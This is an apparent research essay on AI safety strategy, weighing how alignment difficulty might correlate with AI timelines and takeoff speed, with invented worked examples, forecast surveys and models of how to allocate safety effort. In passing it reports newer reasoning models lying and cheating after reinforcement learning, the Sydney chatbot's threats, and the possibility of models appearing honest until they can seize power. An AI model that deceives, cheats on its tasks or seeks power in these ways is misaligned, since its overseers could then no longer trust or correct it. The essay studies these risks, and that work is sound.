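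Brain-like AI might be hard for language models to find even if Yudkowsky is right. A computer can check each lemma of a proof as soon as it is written, but if Byrnes is right that the new kind of AI does nothing impressive until it is nearly finished, early versions will score badly on every test and a language model will have little to guide it. Byrnes's opponents, who expect useful weak versions, should therefore also expect language models to find the new approach more easily. On their view, the new kind of AI would probably arrive sooner but take off more gradually.

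### How safe the current approach looks

The other half of the hypothesis is that language models are unusually easy to align. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes agrees that current models generally seem nice and finds it implausible that they are only acting nice to hide scheming.

Pretraining on human text does not guarantee good behaviour, though. A model can respond to an unfamiliar situation in ways that few people would. Byrnes mentions the Bing chatbot Sydney, which made death threats.

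Later training matters too. By June 2025, heavy users were reporting that the newest reasoning models lied and cheated much more than the previous generation. Those models had gone through more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so the reports fit Byrnes's prediction that such training favours ruthlessness. But faults in some early training tasks had also let models succeed by lying and cheating. Byrnes presumes that developers will fix those faults, so part of the problem may be temporary.

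He compares the developers' position to an exchange rate, where they gain competence but accept a larger share of behaviour that would turn into betrayal. Better training tasks, and perhaps AI that helps people with oversight, could reduce how much that share grows for a given gain in competence. He doesn't know whether the growth can be eliminated. If it can, language models might keep most of their advantage until full automation.

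The behavior of current models is weak evidence about stronger ones. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is low-risk whether or not it is aligned, so we can learn little from its good record about how hard alignment is.

Tests of honesty have a similar weakness, because they could give the same score to a model that works honestly out of habit and one that works honestly only until it has a real chance to seize power. Byrnes's account of training predicts this difficulty. Test results would be stronger evidence against his account if cheating and deception kept falling as developers used increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, and if researchers could confirm from the models' internal workings that the honesty was not just a strategy.

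The correlation between timelines and difficulty also depends on whether language models are easier to align than the alternative, brain-like AI. Nobody has built brain-like AI, so we can't compare the two. Even a language model that often cheats might be easier to align than a system that learnt everything from reward. The reports of lying and cheating are a reason to doubt that language models are safe, but they are little evidence against Forethought's suggestion that language models are safer than other kinds of AI.

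However, the gap between the two kinds of AI may shrink. If language models reach full automation mainly through much more reinforcement learning, they will become more like the AI that Byrnes fears. Short timelines would then be weaker evidence of easy alignment. Training on human text would probably still make alignment easier, but it is unclear how much.

### Brain-imitating AI that improves slowly

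Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss another brain-based possibility, in which hard alignment goes with a *slower* takeoff. They suppose that "neuromorphic" AI, which imitates the brain, would be much harder to understand and control than AI with a clear internal architecture. That would be bad in a fast takeoff, but they suggest that the same opacity might make it harder for the AI to understand and improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Because they think a slow takeoff is much safer, they conclude that people should perhaps prefer the neuromorphic approach.

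An example with made-up numbers shows how the less controllable design could be the safer one:

| | Clear design | Brain-imitating design |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of fast takeoff** | 60% | 20% |
| **Chance of success if takeoff is fast** | 40% | 20% |
| **Chance of success if takeoff is slow** | 80% | 70% |
| **Overall chance of success** | 56% | 60% |

The brain-imitating design does worse at either speed, but better overall because its takeoff is usually slow.

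Byrnes would not accept that opacity implies a slow takeoff. In his scenario, people have worked out the brain's learning algorithm, and they can add artificial neurons, run the system faster or copy it without understanding what it has learnt. Language models are also largely opaque, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that they are already speeding up the development of their successors. An AI can improve a training method without understanding the network it produces. If opacity doesn't slow takeoff at all, the brain-imitating design in the example also has a 60% chance of a fast takeoff, and its overall chance of success falls from 60% to 40%.

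## How a correlation changes the risk and the weight of each scenario

Plausible arguments link hard alignment to fast takeoff, to slow takeoff and to late arrival. To use any of them in a plan, people need a rough estimate of how strong the correlation is and how much its strength matters. Nobody seems to have published a joint forecast of difficulty, timelines and takeoff speed, but several models and surveys cover parts of one.

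### Simulation models

The AI Futures Model simulates timelines and takeoff speed together, and its forecasters report that strong feedback loops are about twice as common in runs where a superhuman coder arrives early. But the model simulates only AI's capabilities, so it can't be used to tell whether alignment is harder in those runs.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) does roughly the reverse. It fixes the speed of takeoff and leaves the productivity of safety research unknown. Low productivity amounts to hard alignment, because each reduction in danger then takes more research. In the model, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. Gan took both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters had only judged them plausible.

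In Gan's scenario, a regulator wants to keep the chance of catastrophe in any month below about 1%, and can allow 12 months of delay before a rival catches up. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as this ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. At the research productivity that fits the scenario, this would take a company at least 17.2 months, even if it devoted all its computing power to safety. The company has 30 months, so the regulator could succeed only if research is at least 0.57 times as productive as that.

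If full-speed takeoff took 9 months instead of 18 and nothing else changed, the company would have 21 months, and the minimum would rise to 0.82. The model doesn't cover whether safety research is more likely to be that productive in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, which a planner would want to know. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) starts from the same 18-month takeoff and 75% risk, and also tries a 36-month takeoff and a 25% risk. These inputs are illustrative too, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely they are to occur together.

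Gan's model shows why a slow takeoff isn't automatically safer. Each advance to a stronger AI model adds risk that doesn't depend on how long the advance takes. Risk also builds up every month that a dangerous model is in use, so a longer takeoff adds to it. The extra time reduces total risk only if safety research makes enough progress in it, which depends on how hard alignment is.

Other models have no separate quantity for difficulty. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* builds on Joe Carlsmith's breakdown of the risk into a series of steps. Several people who discussed the model wanted to split one step in two, to separate the difficulty of creating an aligned system from the likelihood of building a misaligned one.

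### Forecasts for different arrival dates

Forecasters have been more willing to estimate how the risk depends on timing. In September 2022, Lifland's *Forecasting thread* asked forum readers how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, depending on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's future. The following month, the forecasting site Metaculus (2022) opened a similar question. The table shows the Metaculus forecast as of November 2025 and the answers of four people in Lifland's thread, including Katja Grace, who runs large surveys of AI researchers.

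| AGI arrives | Metaculus | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Greenblatt | Grace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2025–2029** | 50% | 60% | 90% | 53% | 12% |
| **2030–2039** | 28% | 55% | 75% | 41% | 11% |
| **2040–2059** | 16% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 8% |
| **2060 or later** | 15% | 45% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

In every column, the risk is lower if AGI arrives later. Lifland's reasons mostly concern the time available for safety work. He gave humanity about even odds of success overall. He thought that in a fifth of all cases people would succeed mainly through hard technical work, and longer timelines would help by giving researchers more time and letting the field grow. In another tenth, alignment would need only common-sense efforts, so timing would hardly matter. The remaining successes would also depend on governments or companies slowing AI down. He was unsure whether extra years would make that easier,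 because developers who cared less about alignment might be in the lead by then.

The fall from 60% to 45% in Lifland's column therefore mostly reflects a forecast of how much safety work gets done, and is weak evidence about whether AI that arrives early would need more of that work.

The closest thing to a forecast that depends on speed is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median answers were:

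| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| **2030** | 0.08% | 1% |
| **2050** | 1% | 5% |
| **2100** | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical work. The comparison mixes short timelines with fast progress, so it can't show which of the two worried the experts more. The definition also leaves out an AI takeover that most people survive. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress raises the risk because it gives policymakers and society less time to adapt. The survey had no question about how hard alignment is.

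### Surveys and shared worldviews

A survey can measure the correlation more directly by asking each person for both a timeline and a risk estimate. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers working on existential risk gave both. The median answers were a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 and a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation between date and risk was only −0.25. For a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to just above zero.

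The correlation in this group may also understate how closely the two beliefs go together. People who expect AGI to be both distant and safe have little reason to work on existential risk, so the survey probably missed many such people. Including them would have strengthened the correlation.

Larger surveys mostly report the results for each question separately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the same expert panel gave 2050 as its median date for AGI, assuming it comes this century. But the institute asked about dates a few weeks before it asked about risk, and the medians don't show whether the experts who expected AGI early also gave high risks. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance.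 Those answers show how common serious concern is among AI researchers, but not which combination of difficulty and speed they were assuming.

Even a strong correlation across people could be misleading. Suppose half the respondents give short timelines and hard alignment an 80% chance each, and the other half give them 20% each. The answers will be perfectly correlated even if every respondent considers the two questions unrelated.

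Sometimes it would be right to act on such a correlation. An outsider who thinks the two camps are equally likely to be right should treat early arrival as evidence for the camp that expected it, and raise their estimate of the chance of hard alignment from 50% to 68%. This makes sense if the camp's forecasts of early arrival and hard alignment come from the same understanding of AI, because success with one is then a reason to trust the other. If its members are just gloomy, or have all read the same essays, early arrival is no evidence that alignment is hard.

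Some evidence suggests that general outlook matters. In 2023 Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 2450.

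Both groups thought AI would very probably exceed human performance at most cognitive work by 2100, so the four-century gap is mostly about what happens afterwards. Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes both a late date and a low risk seem natural. The worried group started from the many animal species that died out after humans arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask participants how their answers to different questions were correlated, and they list this as a problem for future work.

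*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found two clusters of belief among 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, that AI won't have goals of its own and that people can always switch it off. Others saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. The experts who saw AI as a tool preferred shorter timelines. Field asked when people should build AGI, not when they will, so this doesn't contradict the February survey.

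Experts who were more familiar with safety research also tended to be more worried. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. People may pick up several beliefs from the same reading, or those who are already worried may read more safety research.

Asking each person to compare early and late arrival avoids part of the problem. In the table of forecasts by arrival date, Kokotajlo's risk estimate is at least six times Grace's in every period, but both expect less risk if AGI arrives later. Differences between people can't explain this decline, because it appears within each person's answers. But each may still be relying on a general outlook, and the decline could come entirely from having more time.

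### A worked example

There is no good estimate of the correlation, so it helps to know how much difference it would make. Suppose hard alignment and fast takeoff each have a 50% chance, and the risk of catastrophe is as follows (all the numbers are invented).

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier alignment** | 5% | 20% |
| **Hard alignment** | 40% | 90% |

If difficulty and takeoff speed are independent, each box has a 25% chance, and the total risk is the plain average of the four figures, 38.75%.

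The covariance measures how much more often hard alignment and fast takeoff occur together than they would if they were independent:

*covariance = P(hard and fast) − P(hard) × P(fast)*

When both have a 50% chance, the covariance is a quarter of the correlation, so a correlation of +0.4 means a covariance of 0.1. The hard-and-fast box then has a 35% chance instead of 25%. Because each row and column still has to add up to 50%, the easy-and-slow box also gains 10 percentage points, and the other two lose 10 each. The total risk therefore changes by

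*covariance × (90 − 40 − 20 + 5) = covariance × 35 percentage points*

The results for three correlations are:

| Correlation | Chance of hard and fast | Chance of easy and slow | Chance of each other box | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−0.4** | 15% | 15% | 35% | 35.25% |
| **0** | 25% | 25% | 25% | 38.75% |
| **+0.4** | 35% | 35% | 15% | 42.25% |

The formula also works for other probabilities of hard alignment and fast takeoff, but the covariance is then no longer a quarter of the correlation.

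The 35 is the difference between the 50 points that fast takeoff adds to the risk when alignment is hard and the 15 it adds when alignment is easier. If fast takeoff added the same number of points in both rows, the correlation would have no effect on the total, however strong it was.

A positive correlation can also slightly reduce the total risk. A pessimist might put the risk at 80% when alignment is hard and takeoff is slow, leaving the other boxes unchanged. The number in brackets then becomes 90 − 80 − 20 + 5 = −5. It is negative because hard alignment is already so dangerous on this view that a fast takeoff adds only 10 percentage points of risk, compared with 15 when alignment is easier. This is why Lifland's correlation, in which fast takeoff goes with easier alignment, helped optimists and hurt pessimists in the model of available and required work.

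A correlation of 0.4 moves the total risk by 3.5 points, which is a lot for a risk of this kind but less than some other errors would move it. If difficulty and takeoff speed are independent but the chance of hard alignment is 70% instead of 50%, the total rises by 10.5 points. Someone who wants a better estimate of the total should probably spend more time on alignment difficulty than on its correlation with takeoff speed.

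### What the correlation does to the weights

The correlation has a larger effect on where effort should go. A scenario's weight is its probability times its leverage. Suppose one more unit of work removes:

- 0.2 points of risk if alignment is easier and takeoff is slow
- 1 point if alignment is easier and takeoff is fast
- 2 points if alignment is hard and takeoff is slow.

For hard alignment with fast takeoff, consider two possibilities. Work there might be mostly futile, so that one unit removes 0.5 points, or it might be unusually useful and remove 3. With no correlation, the four weights in the futile case are 0.05, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. The last is 13.5% of their sum. The same calculation for the other cases gives the hard-and-fast box these shares of the total weight:

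| Correlation | If one unit removes 0.5 points | If one unit removes 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| **−0.4** | 6.5% | 29% |
| **0** | 13.5% | 48% |
| **+0.4** | 25% | 67% |

The correlation and the number of points both matter a lot. We can compare their effects using odds, here the weight of the hard-and-fast box divided by the weight of everything else. Raising the correlation from −0.4 to +0.4 multiplies those odds by about 4.8, and raising the points from 0.5 to 3 multiplies them by 6.

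The exact factors depend on the ranges chosen, but leverage could easily vary by much more than a factor of six. If one unit removed only 0.05 points, the share would be about 3% even with a correlation of +0.4. So how tractable the problem is when alignment is hard and takeoff is fast matters at least as much as how likely that scenario is.

A scenario's share of the risk can differ greatly from the weight it deserves. In the example, with a correlation of +0.4, hard alignment with fast takeoff accounts for 75% of the total risk. If work on that scenario is mostly futile, it deserves only 25% of the weight, and hard alignment with slow takeoff deserves 43%.

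If safety work does little good in the hard-and-fast scenario, a positive correlation also makes the work less valuable overall. Before anyone knows which scenario is real, one unit of work spread equally over the four scenarios lowers the risk by an average of 0.29 points if the correlation is −0.4, and by 0.17 points if it is +0.4. The positive correlation raises the total risk, but it also puts more of that risk where work does little good. If one unit instead removes 3 points in the hard-and-fast scenario, the average reduction is about 0.39 points at either correlation.

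### When to split effort in proportion to weight

Giving 48% of the effort to a scenario with 48% of the weight is the best split only under a particular assumption about how quickly returns to effort diminish.

To see why, suppose every scenario starts with the same effort, one unit, and let *wᵢ* be the weight of scenario *i* at that point. As effort *e* grows, leverage falls to a fraction *g(e)* of its starting value. If each project helps in only one scenario, the best split makes the next unit equally valuable everywhere:

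*wᵢ × g(eᵢ) = the same number for every scenario*

If effort is proportional to weight, then *eᵢ* = *k* × *wᵢ* for some constant *k*, so *wᵢ* × *g*(*k* × *wᵢ*) has to be the same for every scenario. For this to hold whatever the weights are, *g(e)* has to fall as 1/*e*. Doubling the effort then halves the leverage, which cancels out a doubling of the weight, so a scenario with twice the weight should get twice the effort. Adding up these returns gives a total benefit that grows with the logarithm of effort.

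If returns fall more slowly, the best split favours the scenario with the greatest weight more strongly. If they fall faster, the split is more even. With no correlation and 3 points removed per unit in the hard-and-fast box, the best splits are:

| Doubling the effort cuts leverage by | Easy and slow | Easy and fast | Hard and slow | Hard and fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **About 30%** | 0.3% | 7% | 28% | 64% |
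| **Half (logarithmic returns)** | 3% | 16% | 32% | 48% |
| **Three-quarters** | 10% | 22% | 31% | 38% |

If leverage didn't fall at all, everything should go to the hard-and-fast box.

It is hard to know which row is closest to reality. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, and measuring how quickly that benefit falls as more research is done would be harder. Logarithmic returns are a reasonable guess for a field in which people do the best projects first. They are clearly wrong for very small efforts, because they imply that the first few hours of work on a scenario are almost infinitely valuable. If a useful project needs a team of ten, splitting thirty people equally among four scenarios might achieve nothing in any of them.

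The percentages also describe the whole field's effort, and most funders control only a small part of it. If the best split gives a scenario 48% of all effort and it already receives 60% from others, a small funder should spend its money on the other scenarios rather than put 48% of its own budget into that one.

### Counting lost time twice

The example's risk table already accounts for a fast takeoff leaving less time for safety research. The lost time is the main reason that hard alignment carries a 90% risk with a fast takeoff and only 40% with a slow one. Someone who accepts the table and then argues that hard alignment and fast takeoff must be correlated because of the lost time counts that time twice. Adding a correlation of +0.4 on these grounds would mistakenly raise the total risk from 38.75% to 42.25%.

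The mistake is easy to make because "hard" can refer to the work required or to the shortfall, the part still undone when AI becomes dangerous. The same invented world can be described by its shortfall. Say the risk is 90% if the shortfall is large and 5% if it is small. To match the original table, the chance of a large shortfall has to be:

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier alignment** | 0% | 18% |
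| **Hard alignment** | 41% | 100% |

The work required is still independent of takeoff speed, so each box has a 25% chance. But the chance of a large shortfall is now 59% in a fast takeoff and 21% in a slow one, which is a correlation of 0.39. This correlation exists only because takeoff speed affects how much of the work gets done.

Both descriptions are correct, and both give a total risk of 38.75%. Applying the 0.39 from the description by shortfall to the original table is an error, because that table's rows describe the work required. It gives a total risk of 42.2%, about 3.4 points too high. It also wrongly raises the weight of the hard-and-fast box, from 48% to 66% if one unit of work there removes 3 points.

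It is easy to make the same error with published forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected about five times as much risk this century from rapid progress as from slow progress, and gave lost time as a reason. Anyone who uses those figures and then adds a correlation for lost time counts the lost time twice. Some panellists may also have assumed that rapid progress would make alignment intrinsically harder or easier, in which case the figures already include part of the genuine correlation.

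Forecasters could separate the correlation from the effect of lost time by first defining hard alignment as needing a fixed amount of research labour. They would each estimate how likely alignment is to need that much labour if takeoff is fast and if it is slow. Any difference between the two estimates is the correlation. They would then estimate the risk of catastrophe for each of the four combinations of alignment difficulty and takeoff speed, and only these risk estimates would include the effect of lost time.

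## Whether the most dangerous combination repays extra work

The two-by-two example relied on a guess about how much extra work would help if alignment is hard and takeoff is fast. That guess mattered at least as much as the correlation between alignment difficulty and takeoff speed.

### A recommendation from 2014

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014), in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, argue that technical safety research should generally focus on fast takeoff because others will do less work on that scenario, which is the hedge described earlier. They also argue that people choosing an overall strategy shouldn't assume takeoff will be fast, because their choices may affect how likely that is.

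The case for the hedge also depends on how well researchers can target their work. Nobody knows exactly what form advanced AI will take, so some of today's research may turn out to be useless. In a slow takeoff, researchers would see what form AI was taking, which could make their work several times more valuable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord granted that some research is better done in sequence than in parallel, which favours starting early, but they expected the quantity of later work to outweigh this.

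An example shows why strategy is different. Suppose the chance of success is 25% if takeoff is fast and 50% if it is slow. Making fast takeoff one percentage point less likely then raises the overall chance of success by 0.25 percentage points. Someone who assumes a fast takeoff would see no value in that change.

The same person could also do harm without noticing. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of research on self-improving AI. Studying the dangers of such AI is a sensible hedge, but drawing attention to its power might encourage people to build it. If a project adds 0.4 points through its safety results but makes fast takeoff two points more likely, it does more harm than good.

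A commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay thought fast takeoff was too unlikely to justify the focus on it. They suggested working on takeoffs that last a few years, and thought there might be an advantage in starting early to shape how society approaches a slow one. Cotton-Barratt replied that the answer depends on the leverage in each case combined with its probability.

### What others will do anyway

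In 2022 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research asked how much alignment work other people would do, and which kinds. If takeoff is slow, many alignment problems will show up in ordinary products before AI reaches human level, and companies will work on them for their own reasons. People who mainly worry about catastrophe should then look for the parts of the problem that companies will miss. If takeoff is fast, the danger will never become much more obvious than it was in 2022, and those same people will have to do most of the alignment research themselves.

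Shlegeris had come to expect companies to adopt simple versions of some well-known proposals, such as using AI to help people evaluate other AI, without being urged to. That prediction has held up fairly well. Cotra says the leading companies all plan to use AI more and more in their safety work.

One commenter replied that companies will fix only what their customers can see. A company keeps adjusting its product until the complaints stop, and training on human approval can teach a system to hide its remaining faults. For example, Facebook changed its news feed because users disliked one optimized for clicks, but it has no reason to fix harms that users don't notice or don't trace back to the feed. Shlegeris answered that people would notice even slight misalignment once they used such systems a lot, and that small AI catastrophes would make the larger danger more obvious.

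Another commenter imagined a self-driving car whose makers have corrected its behaviour with 1,001 patches. It drives well most of the time, but the patches are no use for any other kind of AI. A slow takeoff full of work like this would leave the important problems about as neglected as a fast one would.

Someone else argued for starting technical work early even if takeoff is certain to be slow. If takeoff lasts ten years and the research needs eleven, hiring more people may not speed it up enough. Everyone with a supercomputer also has to accept the results and apply them, which could take a long time, as geologists took decades to accept plate tectonics.

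Shlegeris and his critics may be describing different problems. Companies can see and score the ten kinds of misbehaviour that Chen and colleagues' agents reduced, so a slow takeoff would probably bring plenty of work on them. Companies get far less feedback when they judge whether a much more capable system is safe. The total amount of safety work is therefore a poor guide to how neglected a particular problem is.

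### The S-shaped curve

In February 2017 a reader asked whether Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice depended on how likely alignment was to succeed in each kind of takeoff. The reader pictured the chance of success rising along an S-shaped curve as more work is done. Extra work makes a real difference only on the steep middle part of the curve, because at the two ends success is almost impossible or almost certain with or without a little more work. A fast takeoff with hard alignment might be nowhere near the steep part.

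A curve like this arises when people are unsure how much work is enough. Suppose alignment succeeds once the total work reaches some amount *D*, and fails otherwise. If people have done *z* units by the time AI becomes dangerous, one more unit matters only if *D* falls in the small gap it fills:

*gain from one more unit = P(z < D ≤ z + 1)*

Neither danger nor neglect appears in this formula directly. An extra unit is valuable when the existing work might just fall short.

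The objection can be very strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people are confident alignment takes about 100 units of work, and their estimate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. A fast takeoff leaves time for 10 units in total, and a slow one for 100. One more unit then raises the chance of success by about 2 percentage points in the slow takeoff, and by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point in the fast one.

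### Why the scale matters

Cotton-Barratt thought the objection called for only a modest adjustment. No argument about how hard alignment is seemed very robust to him, so he recommended spreading guesses over a wide range. He found the S-curve plausible if its horizontal axis is logarithmic, so that each step along it multiplies the work instead of adding a fixed amount. People would need a very good understanding of the problem, and good reason to trust that understanding, to justify an S-curve on an ordinary axis.

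In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt works out what such ignorance implies. Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of *D* can treat it as log-uniform between a lowest plausible value *x* and a highest one *y*. This means that every doubling within the range is equally likely to contain *D*. The chance of success after *z* units is the share of the range that the work has covered, measured in logarithms:

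*P(success) = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)*

The slope of this function is the gain from additional work:

*gain per unit = 1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ x))*

Suppose the range runs from 1 to 10,000 units, so that ln(*y* ÷ *x*) is about 9.21. After 10 units the chance of success is 25%, and more work adds about 1.1 percentage points per unit. After 100 units the chance is 50%, and more work adds only 0.11 points per unit. Doubling the work adds 7.5 points in both cases, but it takes 10 more units in the first case and 100 more in the second.

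If a fast takeoff allows 10 units and a slow one 100, leverage is ten times higher in the fast one. For projects that help in only one scenario, the next unit should go to fast takeoff as long as its probability is above one in eleven, or about 9%. The commenter who considered fast takeoff too unlikely to focus on would need to put its probability below that.

That threshold depends on the size of the gap in useful work. If Shlegeris's critics are right, and only a tenth of the additional 90 units in a slow takeoff bears on dangerous systems, the useful total is 19 units. The next unit then adds 0.57 points, about half as much as in a fast takeoff. Early work can also attract later work if there is time. A unit that attracts nine more in a slow takeoff does as much good as a unit that attracts none in a fast takeoff.

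Alignment may not be a single problem with a single threshold. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt extends the approach to whole research fields, which contain many separate problems.

The argument doesn't depend on the log-uniform assumption. The next table instead uses an S-curve on a logarithmic axis, with an even chance that 100 units is enough. The typical error is one standard deviation of people's uncertainty about *D*.

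| Typical error in the estimate of *D* | Gain per unit in a fast takeoff (10 units done) | Gain per unit in a slow takeoff (100 units done) |
|---|---|---|
| **A factor of 2** | 0.02 points | 0.58 points |
| **A factor of 3** | 0.40 points | 0.36 points |
| **A factor of 10** | 1.05 points | 0.17 points |

The axis is logarithmic, so the curve looks steepest at 100 units even in the last row. But one more unit is a 10% increase on the 10 units in a fast takeoff and only a 1% increase on 100, so it moves people much further along the axis in the fast case.

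In this example, fast takeoff has the advantage if the estimate of *D* could easily be wrong by more than a factor of three. It surely could be, since Hubinger's steam-engine and Apollo worlds differ by more than a factor of 100 on the rough person-year estimates for steam-engine safety and the Apollo programme. He still takes the Apollo world seriously, though in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P vs. NP. Cotton-Barratt's reply therefore seems right as long as difficulty is unrelated to takeoff speed.

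### How the correlation can cancel the argument

Now suppose that alignment needs at least 100 units of work in a fast takeoff, so that *D* lies between 100 and 10,000. People have done only 10 units, so one more adds nothing in that case. If the range for a slow takeoff hasn't changed, the unit still adds 0.11 points there, so all its value comes from that case. The correlation makes hard alignment and a fast takeoff more likely to occur together, but it also removes the reason to spend the next unit on a fast takeoff.

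Cotton-Barratt recognised that his model can fail when people know that a task has a minimum requirement. If one part of a task is of unknown difficulty and another predictably takes 1,000 units, a total of 500 can't be enough. A comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines. Increasing spending from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made an appreciable difference, but increasing it from $1 million to $2 million would not, because neither of the smaller sums could pay for distributing a vaccine to billions of people. Alignment might have such a minimum if, for example, developers couldn't trust any method until they had tested it on several generations of AI.

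A milder correlation can have the opposite effect. If a fast takeoff rules out only requirements below 5 units, the gain after 10 units rises from 1.1 to 1.3 points, because the remaining probability is spread over a shorter range that still includes 10. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar correction for work that people have already done without success, but it assumes they would have recognised success, which is doubtful for alignment.

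With an S-curve on a logarithmic axis and a typical error of a factor of ten, the change is more gradual. Here is the gain from one more unit in a fast takeoff, again after 10 units:

| Work with an even chance of being enough if takeoff is fast | Gain per unit |
|---|---|
| **10 units** | 1.7 points |
| **100 units** | 1.05 points |
| **1,000 units** | 0.23 points |
| **10,000 units** | 0.02 points |

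The gain in a slow takeoff stays at 0.17 points, as in the earlier table. Extra work still gains more in a fast takeoff if alignment then takes ten times as much work, but not if it takes more than about 14 times as much. The top row corresponds to Lifland's suggestion that alignment needs *less* work if takeoff is fast. If he is right, the worst combination is less likely, but the case for working on fast takeoff is stronger.

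A very large effort might still be worthwhile when a small one isn't. With the 100-unit minimum, adding 250 units raises the chance of success by 21 percentage points in a fast takeoff and by 14 in a slow one. But 250 units is 25 times all the safety work that people would otherwise have done before AI became dangerous, and a fast takeoff leaves the least time to do it.

### The most improvable combination

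Return to the log-uniform range from 1 to 10,000 units, and call alignment hard if it needs more than 100. Hard and easier alignment then have an even chance each. With 10 units of work in a fast takeoff and 100 in a slow one, the four combinations look like this:

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier alignment** | 0% chance of failure; one more unit adds nothing | 50% chance of failure; one more unit adds 2.2 points |
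| **Hard alignment** | 100% chance of failure; one more unit adds 0.22 points | 100% chance of failure; one more unit adds nothing |

Extra work helps most when fast takeoff is combined with easier alignment. Focusing on fast takeoff helps only if alignment turns out to be manageable and people have nearly done enough work. If that is roughly right, researchers who follow Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice should favour methods that could be ready soon and would be enough for a moderately hard problem. Preparing for the hardest version of alignment needs a different justification.

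If difficulty and takeoff speed are independent and fast takeoff has an even chance, each of the four combinations has a 25% chance. A unit of work that applies to all four adds 0.60 points on average. With a correlation of +0.4 it adds 0.36, because probability moves from the two combinations where the unit can help to the two where it can't. With a perfect correlation it adds nothing, because alignment would always be either hopeless with the work available or solved without the extra unit.

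The zeros come from the model's single threshold. If each piece of safety work reduces the risk a little, even when much of the problem remains unsolved, work on the worst combination does some good. But alignment could also consist of several problems that all need to be solved. Forethought points out that progress on one problem is worth less if the others it depends on are likely to remain unsolved. If it depends on five others, each with an independent 50% chance of being solved, the progress is worth only about 3% of what it would be if all five were certain to be solved.

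Carlsmith similarly doubts that the next bit of effort is best spent on safety under the worst technical assumptions. He also finds it disturbingly plausible that alignment is extremely hard, thinks people should try to improve the odds in that case, and is troubled by how many approaches seem to have no plan for it except to die. These views are compatible because work can improve the odds if alignment is hard without being enough for the hardest version. He counts holding back AI development as part of this work, along with solving technical problems.

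*Success without dignity* takes a more hopeful view of the overall situation: "We aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve". This could easily be true on average across scenarios and still be false in the worst one.

### What would justify extra weight

The case against working on the worst combination also needs evidence. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that people too readily call one problem hundreds of times less tractable than another. Suppose that doubling the work on a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. If returns are logarithmic, a problem ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Few solvable problems seem that intractable. Someone who considers the worst combination far less tractable than this should be able to say why. For example,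 the problem may have no solution, returns may be far from logarithmic because a known minimum amount of work is needed, or nobody may have any idea how to begin.

Some pessimists do have such a reason. One commenter on that post mentioned that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long worked on the risk from superintelligence, sees no promising way to approach the core problem.

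Others in the discussion imagined a high school student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without solving it. One thought the student probably had more than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100 hours, even if it looked really hard, because there might be a trick. Another thought less than 1% was reasonable if the student had run out of methods and couldn't learn new ones. A fast takeoff could put safety researchers in that position by leaving them no time to learn new methods, unless AI systems found some.

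People who want extra effort for the worst combination therefore need a reason to think that the work required might be only slightly more than what will otherwise get done. Showing that the combination is dangerous, neglected and likelier than it looks is not enough. This is much easier to judge for a specific project than for a general appeal to hard alignment. The project's supporters could explain what it would contribute if takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and why companies wouldn't do it anyway. They would also have to consider whether it might speed up takeoff.

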